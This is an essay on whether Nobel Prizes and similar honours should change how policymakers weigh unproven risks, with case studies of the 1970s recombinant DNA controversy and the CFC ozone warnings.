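# How scientific honours affect policymakers' belief in risks that lack direct evidence

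## What an honour can tell a policymaker about an unproven risk

Governments sometimes have to decide about dangers that nobody has yet seen. In the 1970s biologists worried that bacteria carrying spliced genes might escape from laboratories, and in the 1980s atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could chill the planet. Others warned about the ozone layer, the climate and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. In all five cases some of the people giving the warning held a Nobel Prize or a comparable award, or went on to win one. Few of the politicians who heard them could check the science, so they had to decide how much the speakers' reputations should count.

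A *scientific honour* is a formal mark of eminence given by other scientists, such as a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award (computing's nearest equivalent) or election to a national academy. A *speculative risk* is a possible harm that theory, models or analogy support but that nobody has directly observed. "Speculative" here describes the evidence for the harm, not how likely it is.

Honours might affect a policymaker's attention, beliefs or actions, and any of these can change without the others. Suppose a legislator hears a laureate warn about engineered microbes. She might schedule a hearing (attention), raise her estimate of the chance of a serious accident from one in 100 to one in 20 (belief), or vote to license the laboratories (action). She may hold the hearing to please constituents and leave it with the same estimate, or she may come to think an accident likely and still vote against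 licensing because it would drive the research abroad.

Cost alone can determine whether a policymaker acts on a risk they believe in. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock compare spending a few trillion dollars on orbital defences against asteroids with spending a few hundred million on finding and tracking most of them. The odds of an impact are the same in both cases, but a government could sensibly buy the tracking and refuse the defences.

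### Four ways an honour could matter

An honour may make people readier to believe the speaker. Psychologists use *source credibility* to mean how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied the name printed at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, which nobody had done at the time. Some students read it under the name of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, and others under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Beforehand, 93.7% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

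Among Oppenheimer's 25 readers, a net 36% moved towards the article's conclusion, compared with a net 0% of *Pravda*'s 36 readers. Across all four topics, the net movement was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students scored about equally on a quiz about the facts whichever kind of source they read, so the difference in acceptance wasn't due to how much they had learned.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about laureates. The gap had vanished four weeks later, when agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers kept some of the content but stopped connecting it with its author, and a legislator may well vote months or years after the testimony. The experiment also had no neutral source for comparison, as they acknowledged, so distrust of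 *Pravda* may explain the gap better than trust in Oppenheimer does. Oppenheimer, who never won a Nobel Prize, differed from *Pravda* far more than a laureate differs from an equally expert colleague without a prize. Later experiments are closer to the case of an expert warning.

An honour may also bring press coverage. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton used Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates to describe how recognition brings more recognition, a pattern he named after a verse in Matthew's gospel. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint papers and simultaneous discoveries, while unknown ones get too little. One physicist admitted that he was probably now getting credit for "things other people figured out". Merton also proposed that the scientific community notices a finding sooner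 when an eminent scientist presents it.

Merton cited a survey of American physicists by Jonathan and Stephen Cole that fits the proposal. It scored how visible each physicist's work was to the others, and Nobel laureates scored 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, holders of lesser awards 38, and physicists with no award 17. Since good work attracts both prizes and readers, these scores alone cannot show how much the prizes contributed. More than fifty years later, Farys and Wolbring (2021), in *Matthew effects in science and the serial diffusion of ideas*, noted that Merton's original case, the Nobel Prize, still lacked a rigorous quantitative analysis. If specialists choose what to read by the author's standing, reporters, who have much less to judge by, plausibly choose whom to telephone the same way.

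Coverage matters because news influences which issues people consider important, an effect called *agenda-setting*. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, the communication scholar Maxwell McCombs traces the research to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in the 1968 presidential election, where the issues that voters called most important closely matched the previous month's news. More than 300 studies followed. Most comparisons of how issues rank in the news and among the public give correlations of +0.50 or higher, where +1 would mean identical order.

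The match between news coverage and the public's priorities is closest among people who find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it. For newspapers, the correlation was +0.29 among people with little need for guidance and +0.68 among those with a great need. Many readers seem likely to fall into the second group when the subject is a grave danger that nobody has observed. Coverage has less influence when people consider a subject irrelevant. McCombs gives the example of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which received saturation coverage but which most Americans did not use to judge his performance in office.

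A correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show which causes the other, because editors also follow their readers' concerns. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues described the early results as confused on this point. Experiments in which Iyengar and Donald Kinder controlled what viewers watched gave firmer evidence that coverage has an effect. Viewers who saw heavy coverage of an issue gave it more weight when they judged the president. These findings are about public attention. A voter can rank a danger among the most important national issues and still think it improbable, and the effect may reach officials only through their voters.

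Hearings and private briefings are a more direct path. A committee chair with only a few witness seats has good reason to invite a laureate, whose name justifies the choice and may attract press coverage. The laureate can then answer objections in person and meet the staff who draft bills. The formal setting seems to add little. In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) ran many survey experiments and found that describing a statement as testimony to Congress or a court rarely changed people's responses significantly. His respondents were ordinary people reading about testimony, so the result does not rule out an effect on a senator in the room, but it makes it unlikely that a warning persuades the wider public merely because someone gave it under oath.

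The remaining way an honour can influence a policymaker is through its effect on other scientists. A junior researcher who says in public that an unobserved catastrophe is plausible risks looking foolish. Agreeing is less risky once a laureate has said it, so a policymaker who heard the warning from one eccentric last year may see fifty scientists sign a statement of it this year. Whether those signatures should persuade her depends on why the scientists signed.

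### How far a warning should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a benchmark. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the warning if the risk is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if the risk is not real. Suppose a policymaker gives a risk a probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A laureate warns her about it, and she judges that the laureate is three times as likely to do so if the risk is real as if it is not, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds become 3 to 49, a probability of about 5.8%. Her probability has nearly tripled, but she should still think the risk is probably not real.

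Raising a policymaker's estimate of the risk from 2% to 5.8% may be enough to change what she does. If a precaution costs 4% as much as the harm would and prevents it completely, it is worth taking at 5.8% but not at 2%.

The calculation assumes that she had this laureate in mind before knowing what he would say. Usually a journalist or a campaign has found her a laureate who warned. If there are 200 laureates, and each independently has a 3% chance of warning if the risk is real and a 1% chance if it is not, the ratio for each is still three. But the chance that at least one of them warns is 99.8% if the risk is real and 86.6% if it is not, a ratio of only 1.15. Learning that "a Nobel laureate has warned" should then raise her belief in the risk from 2% to 2.3%. If at least one laureate was certain to warn whether or not the risk was real, the ratio is one and her belief should stay at 2%.

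More warnings help only when the scientists reach their judgements separately. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of three, multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and raise the policymaker's belief from 2% to 99.9%. If only the first scientist reaches his own view, and the other nine sign because he did and would have signed whether or not the danger was real, their signatures have a likelihood ratio of one. Her belief then stays at 5.8%, the level it reached after the first warning. Even if each of the nine is 1% likelier to sign when the danger is real, all ten warnings bring her only to 6.3%.

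Real groups of scientists fall between these cases. They read the same papers, and ten people who rely on one computer model share its mistakes even if they never copied each other. A laureate who speaks out also makes it safer for colleagues to sign, which makes their signatures hard to interpret. The signatures deserve nearly full weight if the colleagues had worked through the problem themselves and kept quiet for fear of ridicule, but almost none if they signed out of deference. The published letter looks the same either way, so a policymaker would have to ask the signatories what they had concluded before the laureate spoke.

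The ratio of three in this calculation represents how well the speaker tells real dangers from false ones, not whether they hold a medal. An unhonoured specialist may be just as good at this. In that case the prize should make no difference to whether the policymaker believes the warning, though it may determine whether they hear it at all.

### What the committee judged, and what it did not

Prize committees assess finished work in a particular field, and by Merton's account they seldom honour bad work. They also leave out a great deal of good work, because places are few. He called this the forty-first chair, after the French Academy, whose forty seats never held Descartes, Molière or Proust. Dmitri Mendeleev, the chemist who devised the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, whose laboratory identified DNA as the carrier of heredity, never received a Nobel Prize. A policymaker can therefore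 treat a medal as good evidence that its holder once did excellent research, but can infer very little about a scientist who disagrees with the holder from that scientist's lack of one.

As Merton put it, "Once a Nobel laureate, always a Nobel laureate." A chemist keeps the title when she turns to military strategy, and forty years after the work that earned it. Most warnings also contain several kinds of claim. One might be that a compound breaks down in a certain way, that industry will release a certain amount of it, and that governments will not act in time. A chemistry prize bears on the first claim, perhaps strongly, but the other two are forecasts about companies and politics.

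Forecasts of that sort have a poor record. Tetlock asked about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and others for roughly 28,000 predictions over a period of years, then compared them with events. According to Gardner and Tetlock, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. They write that knowledge reaches diminishing returns at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Beyond that level, the predictive value that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add is "disconcertingly close to zero". They give no separate score for laureates, so their remark about prizes extends the general result about credentials.

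*Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006), a *Fortune* column on Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, picked out fame as the one trait that consistently separated the forecasters, with more famous experts making worse predictions. Style of thinking probably explains this. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many. His hedgehogs applied a single theory everywhere and were quick to call an outcome certain or impossible, and broadcasters prefer guests who sound sure. His foxes hedged, and forecast better. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock adds that good political judgement was also inversely related to a quality valued in scientists, the tenacity to reduce apparent complexity to something simple. A habit of mind that helps to win a scientific prize may therefore be a handicap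 in predicting politics.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock's questions were deliberately hard and controversial, so experts had no chance to show how much they reliably know. The objection is fair, and it supports trusting a laureate on settled chemistry. It gives less support to a laureate's warning about an unobserved catastrophe, which is a hard and controversial question almost by definition. Tetlock's volunteers mostly specialised in politics and economics, and the fame he measured came from the media, so his data don't justify concluding that a prize-winning physicist is wrong about physics. The safer inference is that celebrity is no reason for extra confidence when the physicist predicts what societies will do.

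### Honours that arrive after the event

Honours often come after warnings, because committees reward accomplished work and may wait for others to confirm it. This makes it harder to learn from history how honours affect policymakers. A young scientist can publish an alarming calculation, see measurements confirm it, and win a prize only after governments have signed a treaty. Someone looking back sees a laureate whose warning the world heeded, but the prize cannot have influenced the ministers, who acted before it was awarded.

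The causation may even run the other way, since a warning that proves correct can earn the honour. Scientists win no prizes for warnings that came to nothing, so a list of laureates who once gave warnings makes laureates look better at judging risks than they were. Even where the honour came first, something else may have persuaded policymakers, such as new measurements that appeared in the same months or a visible accident that frightened the public. For each hearing, vote or treaty, one therefore has to establish which honours the speaker held and what evidence existed at the time.

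Even the correct date of an honour can mislead, because the scientist may have received others earlier. Many scientists enter a national academy years before they win a Nobel Prize, if they ever do. In the Coles' survey, academy members scored 72 for visibility and laureates scored 85. A well-briefed congressional aide could therefore regard a scientist as one of the most eminent people in the field even if newspapers had never mentioned them.

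## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1980

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments, and biologists stopped. Nobody had fallen ill, and the eleven admitted that they had very little data. The episode seems to show eminent people persuading others to take a speculative risk seriously, though only one of the eleven had a Nobel Prize at the time. That was James Watson, who seven months later wanted to end the pause without strict rules.

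### The technique and the fear

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The method relied on restriction enzymes, proteins from bacteria that cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it cuts will attach to each other. Researchers could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. They could then put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would copy the gene every time it divided.

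Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an early experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The fullest account of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981. In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved bacteria. Berg had belonged to the National Academy of Sciences since 1966 and Pollack was a junior researcher, so Pollack's argument, rather than his standing, presumably persuaded Berg.

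For such an experiment to cause a disaster, the foreign gene had to work in its new host and do harm there. The bacterium then had to escape, survive outside the laboratory, and either spread or pass the gene to a hardier strain. Nobody had measured the probability of any of these steps.

The nearest thing to evidence came from SV40 itself, which had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine in the 1950s. Virologists who met in January 1973 to discuss laboratory hazards found no sign of unusual cancer rates among the several million recipients, though they still lacked a thorough study. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale told the meeting that precautions would use up grant money and delay cancer research, and that researchers should accept some risk.

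### The call for a pause

In June 1973, at a private conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described using EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, in about half an hour, the participants who had not yet left voted to write to the National Academy. In their draft, Singer and Söll (1973) called some of the new hybrids "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and asked for a study committee. Neither held a major honour, but they could tell the Academy that a majority at a leading conference in the field shared their concern, and its president, Philip Handler, took the matter up. Singer suggested Berg as chairman.

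Berg had a new reason for urgency because other laboratories, according to Time's *Doomsday*, were asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. He met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974, and in July the enlarged committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers or found ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also urged caution in splicing animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. It said its concern was based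 on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Three more of the eleven signatories later won Nobel Prizes, so the list looks more distinguished today than it did in 1974.

| Scientist | Nobel Prize | Part in the controversy |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Lederberg | 1958 | Opposed the Asilomar statement in 1975; defended the research to Cambridge in 1976 |
| Arthur Kornberg | 1959 | Wrote a letter on the dispute in 1976 |
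| James Watson | 1962 | Signed the 1974 letter; opposed the Asilomar statement |
| George Wald | 1967 | Argued against doing the work in universities and cities |
| David Baltimore | October 1975 | Signed the 1974 letter; helped to organise Asilomar |
| Howard Temin | October 1975 | Wrote a letter on the dispute in 1976 |
| Daniel Nathans | 1978 | Signed the 1974 letter; worked with Berg on a 1977 statement against legislation |
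| Paul Berg | 1980 | Led the 1974 committee and Asilomar; opposed legislation in 1977 |
| Maxine Singer | None | Co-wrote the 1973 letter; helped to organise Asilomar |
| Erwin Chargaff | None | Opposed the research |

Scientists complained about the letter, but they all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo arguing for tighter limits. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson, an expert on gut infections, called the letter pompous.

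The signatories were restraining themselves as well as others. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, another signatory, had done the pioneering work with plasmids, and Berg had already shelved one of his own experiments. Scientists rarely halt their own research over a danger they don't believe in, so the warning was fairly strong evidence of danger, whatever prizes the signatories held. But in Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (1976), a group of radical scientists objected that the letter came from research directors who stood to gain from the technique. People who expect to profit from a new method may still want to prevent an early accident, but they may also prefer to write the safety rules themselves.

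### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the roughly 150 scientists to invite, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Baltimore, who had not yet won his Nobel Prize, opened the meeting by warning the participants that if they failed to agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

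The two Nobel laureates most active in the debate both argued against strict rules. Lederberg, who won his prize for work on how bacteria exchange genes, worried about the draft recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Watson called for an end to the pause, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that scientists might face, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. By Fredrickson's account, the panel made the participants more determined to reach an agreement themselves.

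The organisers drafted a statement overnight. It allowed most work to resume with safeguards matched to the estimated hazard, and prohibited some experiments for the time being. When Berg called for a vote just before lunch, only four or five people opposed it, among them Cohen and two Nobel laureates, Watson and Lederberg, the latter an authority on the bacterium in question. The next day the NIH's new advisory committee sided with the majority and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

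Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist with no such standing, had more success. In 1971 Watson pressed him for some hybrid viruses, and Lewis asked that recipients first agree to take precautions. At Asilomar he was the only member of the virus panel to hold out for stricter conditions, including specially weakened carriers for animal-virus DNA. A day later the panel revised its report to endorse weakened carriers for such work. The British biologist Sydney Brenner had also been promoting the idea, so Lewis was not solely responsible, but his case shows that a participant could influence the outcome without scientific honours.

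Asilomar also brought the issue to politicians. According to Time, newspapers that had paid little attention now printed alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi report in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* that he complained the scientists were making public policy in private.

### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge hearings

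The NIH issued its full guidelines in the summer of 1976, with two scales of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers like those at germ-warfare laboratories. The biological scale ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, to EK3, strains so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, with animal tests to confirm it. The NIH banned some experiments outright, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes. It funded most of the research and could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, but it had no such power over private companies.

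The Federation of American Scientists, a group that lobbies on science policy, observed in *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) that the rules had grown steadily stricter during drafting while many researchers had grown less worried. It described three camps of equally informed biologists: those who thought the rules excessive, those who supported them, and those who saw real danger and wanted more of the work done in the most secure laboratories. Some in the first camp had accepted the rules only because they expected the public to demand something worse.

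The federation also recorded how little data anyone had for calculating the risk. One eminent biochemist guessed that the chance of creating a disease-causing hybrid was about one in 100 million, too low in his view to justify strict regulation. The federation replied with its own guess that an epidemic might kill between one million and 50 million people, and argued that one in 100 million is not so remote if public concern rises with the square of the death toll.

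Meanwhile Harvard was planning a containment laboratory for the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor and a long-standing enemy of the university, called public hearings for 23 June and 7 July 1976. According to MIT's transcript of *Hypothetical Risk*, he asked the visiting scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. The councillors questioned a panel that included five scientists, none of them Nobel laureates: Mark Ptashne and Daniel Branton of Harvard, Singer, and two critics of the work, Jonathan King of MIT and Ruth Hubbard of Harvard.

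The laureates made their case mostly in letters and articles. Wald, a Harvard biologist who had won his prize for research on the eye, was the most prominent opponent. That October, in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (Wald, 1976), he argued that evolution takes millions of years to establish a change in a single amino acid, while the new method moved whole blocks of genes between species overnight. He doubted that anyone could enforce the guidelines, noting that they required insect control at every level and that ants infested the 50-year-old building where he worked. He also cited a report for the NIH that counted 423 infections and three deaths over 25 years among workers at Fort Detrick, the army's germ-warfare laboratory.

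The Fort Detrick figures are good evidence that microbes infect laboratory staff despite careful containment. But they concern organisms that already caused disease, and the question in Cambridge was whether splicing could make a harmless one dangerous. Wald wanted to confine the work to a few national or regional laboratories, away from universities and crowded cities, but did not ask for a worldwide ban.

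In a letter to Vellucci that August (*The Nobel Letters*, 1976), Lederberg had already argued that most of the risks were "purely conjectural" and the guidelines far stricter than public health required. He thought the elaborate precautions had themselves frightened people. The letter appeared in the magazine *The Sciences*, with letters from Kornberg and Temin, as part of an article by Wald called "The Case Against Genetic Engineering". Berg (1976), who did not yet have a Nobel Prize, told the council that the risks were "largely conjectural" and warned it against "self-appointed vigilante groups".

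Eminent scientists outside Harvard also opposed the research. Chargaff, a retired Columbia biochemist, fits Merton's forty-first chair because his measurements helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA but he never shared their prize. He asked, in a passage that Time quoted, whether scientists had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy their ambition and curiosity. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology and belonged to the National Academy, feared the consequences of crossing a natural barrier between species. Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents".

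A councillor could learn little here by counting scientists' honours. Lederberg's expertise was more relevant, since he knew far more than Wald about bacterial genes, but he also belonged to the profession that the city was proposing to restrict.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and referred the question to a board of local residents, including Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. Wald spoke against the work at a council meeting that month. In February the council rejected a ban proposed by Vellucci, as Dalton reported in *City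 Council Approves DNA Research*, and turned nearly all the board's advice into law. Wald's prominence did not persuade the board. It probably helped to bring the issue to a hearing and to win the moratorium, though Vellucci's feud with Harvard gave him reason enough to act.

In June 2026, actors restaged the 1976 hearing in the same room. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the original hearing with helping Cambridge become a world centre of biotechnology.

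### The bills that failed

In the spring of 1977 many researchers were asking Congress for a law that would set uniform national rules, but they then turned against Kennedy's Senate bill, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The bill proposed an 11-member national commission with six members from outside biology. The commission would license and inspect laboratories and could fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. In the House, Paul Rogers's subcommittee drafted a milder, two-year measure to extend the NIH's safety requirements to privately funded work.

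Some of the people who had raised the alarm now led the opposition to legislation. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that it was advancing just as new findings had convinced them that the work was safe. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth largely dismissed the fear that K-12 could become a dangerous gut microbe, and one chemist pointed out in *Science* that five years of work had produced no reported infection.

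Berg's private letters show that the lobbying was deliberate. On 13 September 1977 he sent Nathans four drafts of a public statement and told him that Kennedy was reportedly withdrawing his bill (Berg 1977). If they could get an Academy committee to publicly oppose legislation, he wrote, "even Rogers might back off". Berg's *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation* (1977) now described the original fear that new genes would spread from *E. coli* as "premature, and probably, unwarranted". Berg and Nathans had not yet won Nobel Prizes. Their influence came from their part in the 1974 letter, because having once asked for restraint made them unusually credible when they said it was no longer necessary.

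Universities lobbied too. By June 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard was pressing for a clause that would let federal standards override local ones. Congress passed none of the bills, and at the end of 1978 the NIH began to relax its guidelines. Berg won the 1980 Nobel Prize in chemistry for research on nucleic acids "with particular regard to recombinant-DNA". The prize came too late to influence the pause, the 1976 guidelines or the fate of the bills.

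### Why scientists stopped

Prestige within the field helped to win the pause more than public honours did. Berg's colleagues knew his work, the Academy endorsed his committee, and the invitations to Asilomar went to leading molecular biologists. Nobel Prizes explain little, since the laureates who spoke most forcefully against restrictions at Asilomar lost the vote.

Control over materials and funding probably mattered as much. Researchers often had to request the plasmids and enzymes for these experiments from the signatories or their friends, and most depended on the NIH for money. The NIH had no rules in force in 1974, so it did not compel anyone to join the pause, but few people would have wanted to defy the colleagues who reviewed their grant applications. It was also unusual for scientists to run such an arrangement themselves. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*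 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), an editorial for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, contrasts that meeting, organised by individual scientists, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into force a month later.

Scientists' wish to keep legislators out explains the later stages better than the beginning. Pollack's call in 1971 and the New Hampshire vote in 1973 came before any politician had shown interest. By the end of Asilomar, scientists plainly feared outside control, and in 1977 that fear drove their lobbying. The precautions may also have made legislation more likely for a while, as Lederberg believed. When asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, Berg replied that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to *An Absolute Good?* in Distillations.

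The historian Susan Wright gives less weight to scientists' fears and more to their interests. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) argues that governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public settled the matter by pressing their interests, not by solving the technical problems. The field was certainly attracting money. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* described molecular biologists briefing Wall Street, and Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents. Wright's best evidence is her comparison with Britain, set out at length in her book *Molecular Politics*. British officials had the same science, but they gave trade unions seats on the committee that oversaw the research, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. The two converged after 1978, when worries about international competition grew.

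Wright's comparison explains why the two countries differed for a time. It explains less well why both relaxed their rules, because evidence of safety and commercial pressure were growing in the same years, and either could have caused the change. But most of that evidence concerned the K-12 strain of E. coli, and even in his draft against legislation Berg conceded that scientists still needed to do more experiments on other organisms.

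## The ozone layer, 1974 to 1995

Like Paul Berg, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina won a Nobel Prize years after they raised the alarm. They warned in 1974 that a widely used family of chemicals would destroy ozone, and they shared the chemistry prize in October 1995, when most governments had already agreed to ban those chemicals. Some members of the US House of Representatives were still fighting the ban that autumn, and one of them publicly criticized the award.

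### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies more than six miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam.

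Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gas went afterwards. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, and rain does not wash them out, so they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split them, which frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a pair of reactions:

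Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a less reactive compound. Two scientists at the University of Michigan had proposed this reaction in 1973, but they thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine. Molina and Rowland had found a large source of it.

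Some CFCs last more than a century, so a government that waited for proof before stopping production would be accepting decades of further damage. But in 1974 nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The amount overhead changes from day to day, with the seasons and with the solar cycle, which makes a decline of a few per cent hard to detect.

Rowland was a respected chemist who had won no famous prize, and Molina had only recently finished his doctorate. Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, which may have reduced his credibility among scientists. Grundmann (2002) reports in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* that many colleagues considered him an extremist until the mid-1980s.

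### The spray-can ban

American officials took the prediction seriously within a year. In June 1975 a federal task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern", according to *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, a legal analysis written that year. The task force wanted to end uses that released the two main CFCs unless someone disproved a major part of the theory within two and a half years. This put the burden of proof on the chemicals' defenders. But the task force put off the decision to regulate until the National Academy of Sciences had finished studying the question.

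*Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, lists others who didn't wait. Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, gave up CFCs that same month, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. In July, however, the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's request for action because it thought the evidence insufficient.

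In September 1976 the Academy published two reports that supported the theory but advised the government to put off regulation for up to two years while scientists improved the data. They recommended restricting some uses after that if an eventual ozone loss of more than a few per cent still looked like a major possibility. Physics Today reported the advice under the headline *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*. Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* describes how, within a month, federal agencies were announcing plans to phase out CFC propellants. Officials accepted the Academy's judgement of the chemistry but ignored its advice on timing.

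In 1977, Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health or welfare, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. In 1978, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, the United States banned nonessential uses of CFCs as aerosol propellants.

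The low cost of replacing CFC aerosols probably did as much as the Academy to make banning them possible. Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance* that companies could already sell roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane, and that customers were switching to them. Even a policymaker who thought the theory had only a modest chance of being right could reasonably ban CFC hairspray. The CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners had no easy replacement, and governments did not restrict them for another decade.

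The table sets the honours that Rowland and Molina received beside the evidence and the decisions.

| Year | Evidence | Decisions | Honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their prediction | | |
| 1976 | Academy reports support the theory | US agencies propose to phase out CFC sprays | Rowland wins the Tolman Award |
| 1978 | | US ban on nonessential CFC sprays | Rowland joins the National Academy |
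| 1983 | | | Both win the Tyler Prize, an environmental award |
| 1985 | British team reports the Antarctic hole | Vienna Convention, without controls | |
| 1987 | Antarctic expedition measures chlorine | Montreal Protocol | |
| 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the Northern Hemisphere | DuPont promises to stop making CFCs | |
| 1989 | | Protocol takes effect | Rowland wins the Japan Prize |
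| 1992 | | Governments bring the ban forward to the end of 1995 | |
| 1995 | | Congress considers bills to undo or delay the ban | Both win the Nobel Prize with Paul Crutzen |

Rowland was no longer an obscure critic by the time governments negotiated a treaty, but the timing of his honours doesn't match the timing of their decisions. American agencies acted against aerosol sprays two years before he joined the Academy. Governments still could not agree on controls after he and Molina won the Tyler Prize in 1983, and the Vienna Convention they signed in March 1985 contained none. It covered research, cooperation and monitoring, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people found it disappointing.

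### The Antarctic hole

Two months after the Vienna signing, Joseph Farman and two British colleagues reported in *Nature* that ozone above Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. By 1984 the October level was more than 40% below that of the 1960s. According to the National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation*, most scientists reacted with disbelief because existing theory had not predicted the loss.

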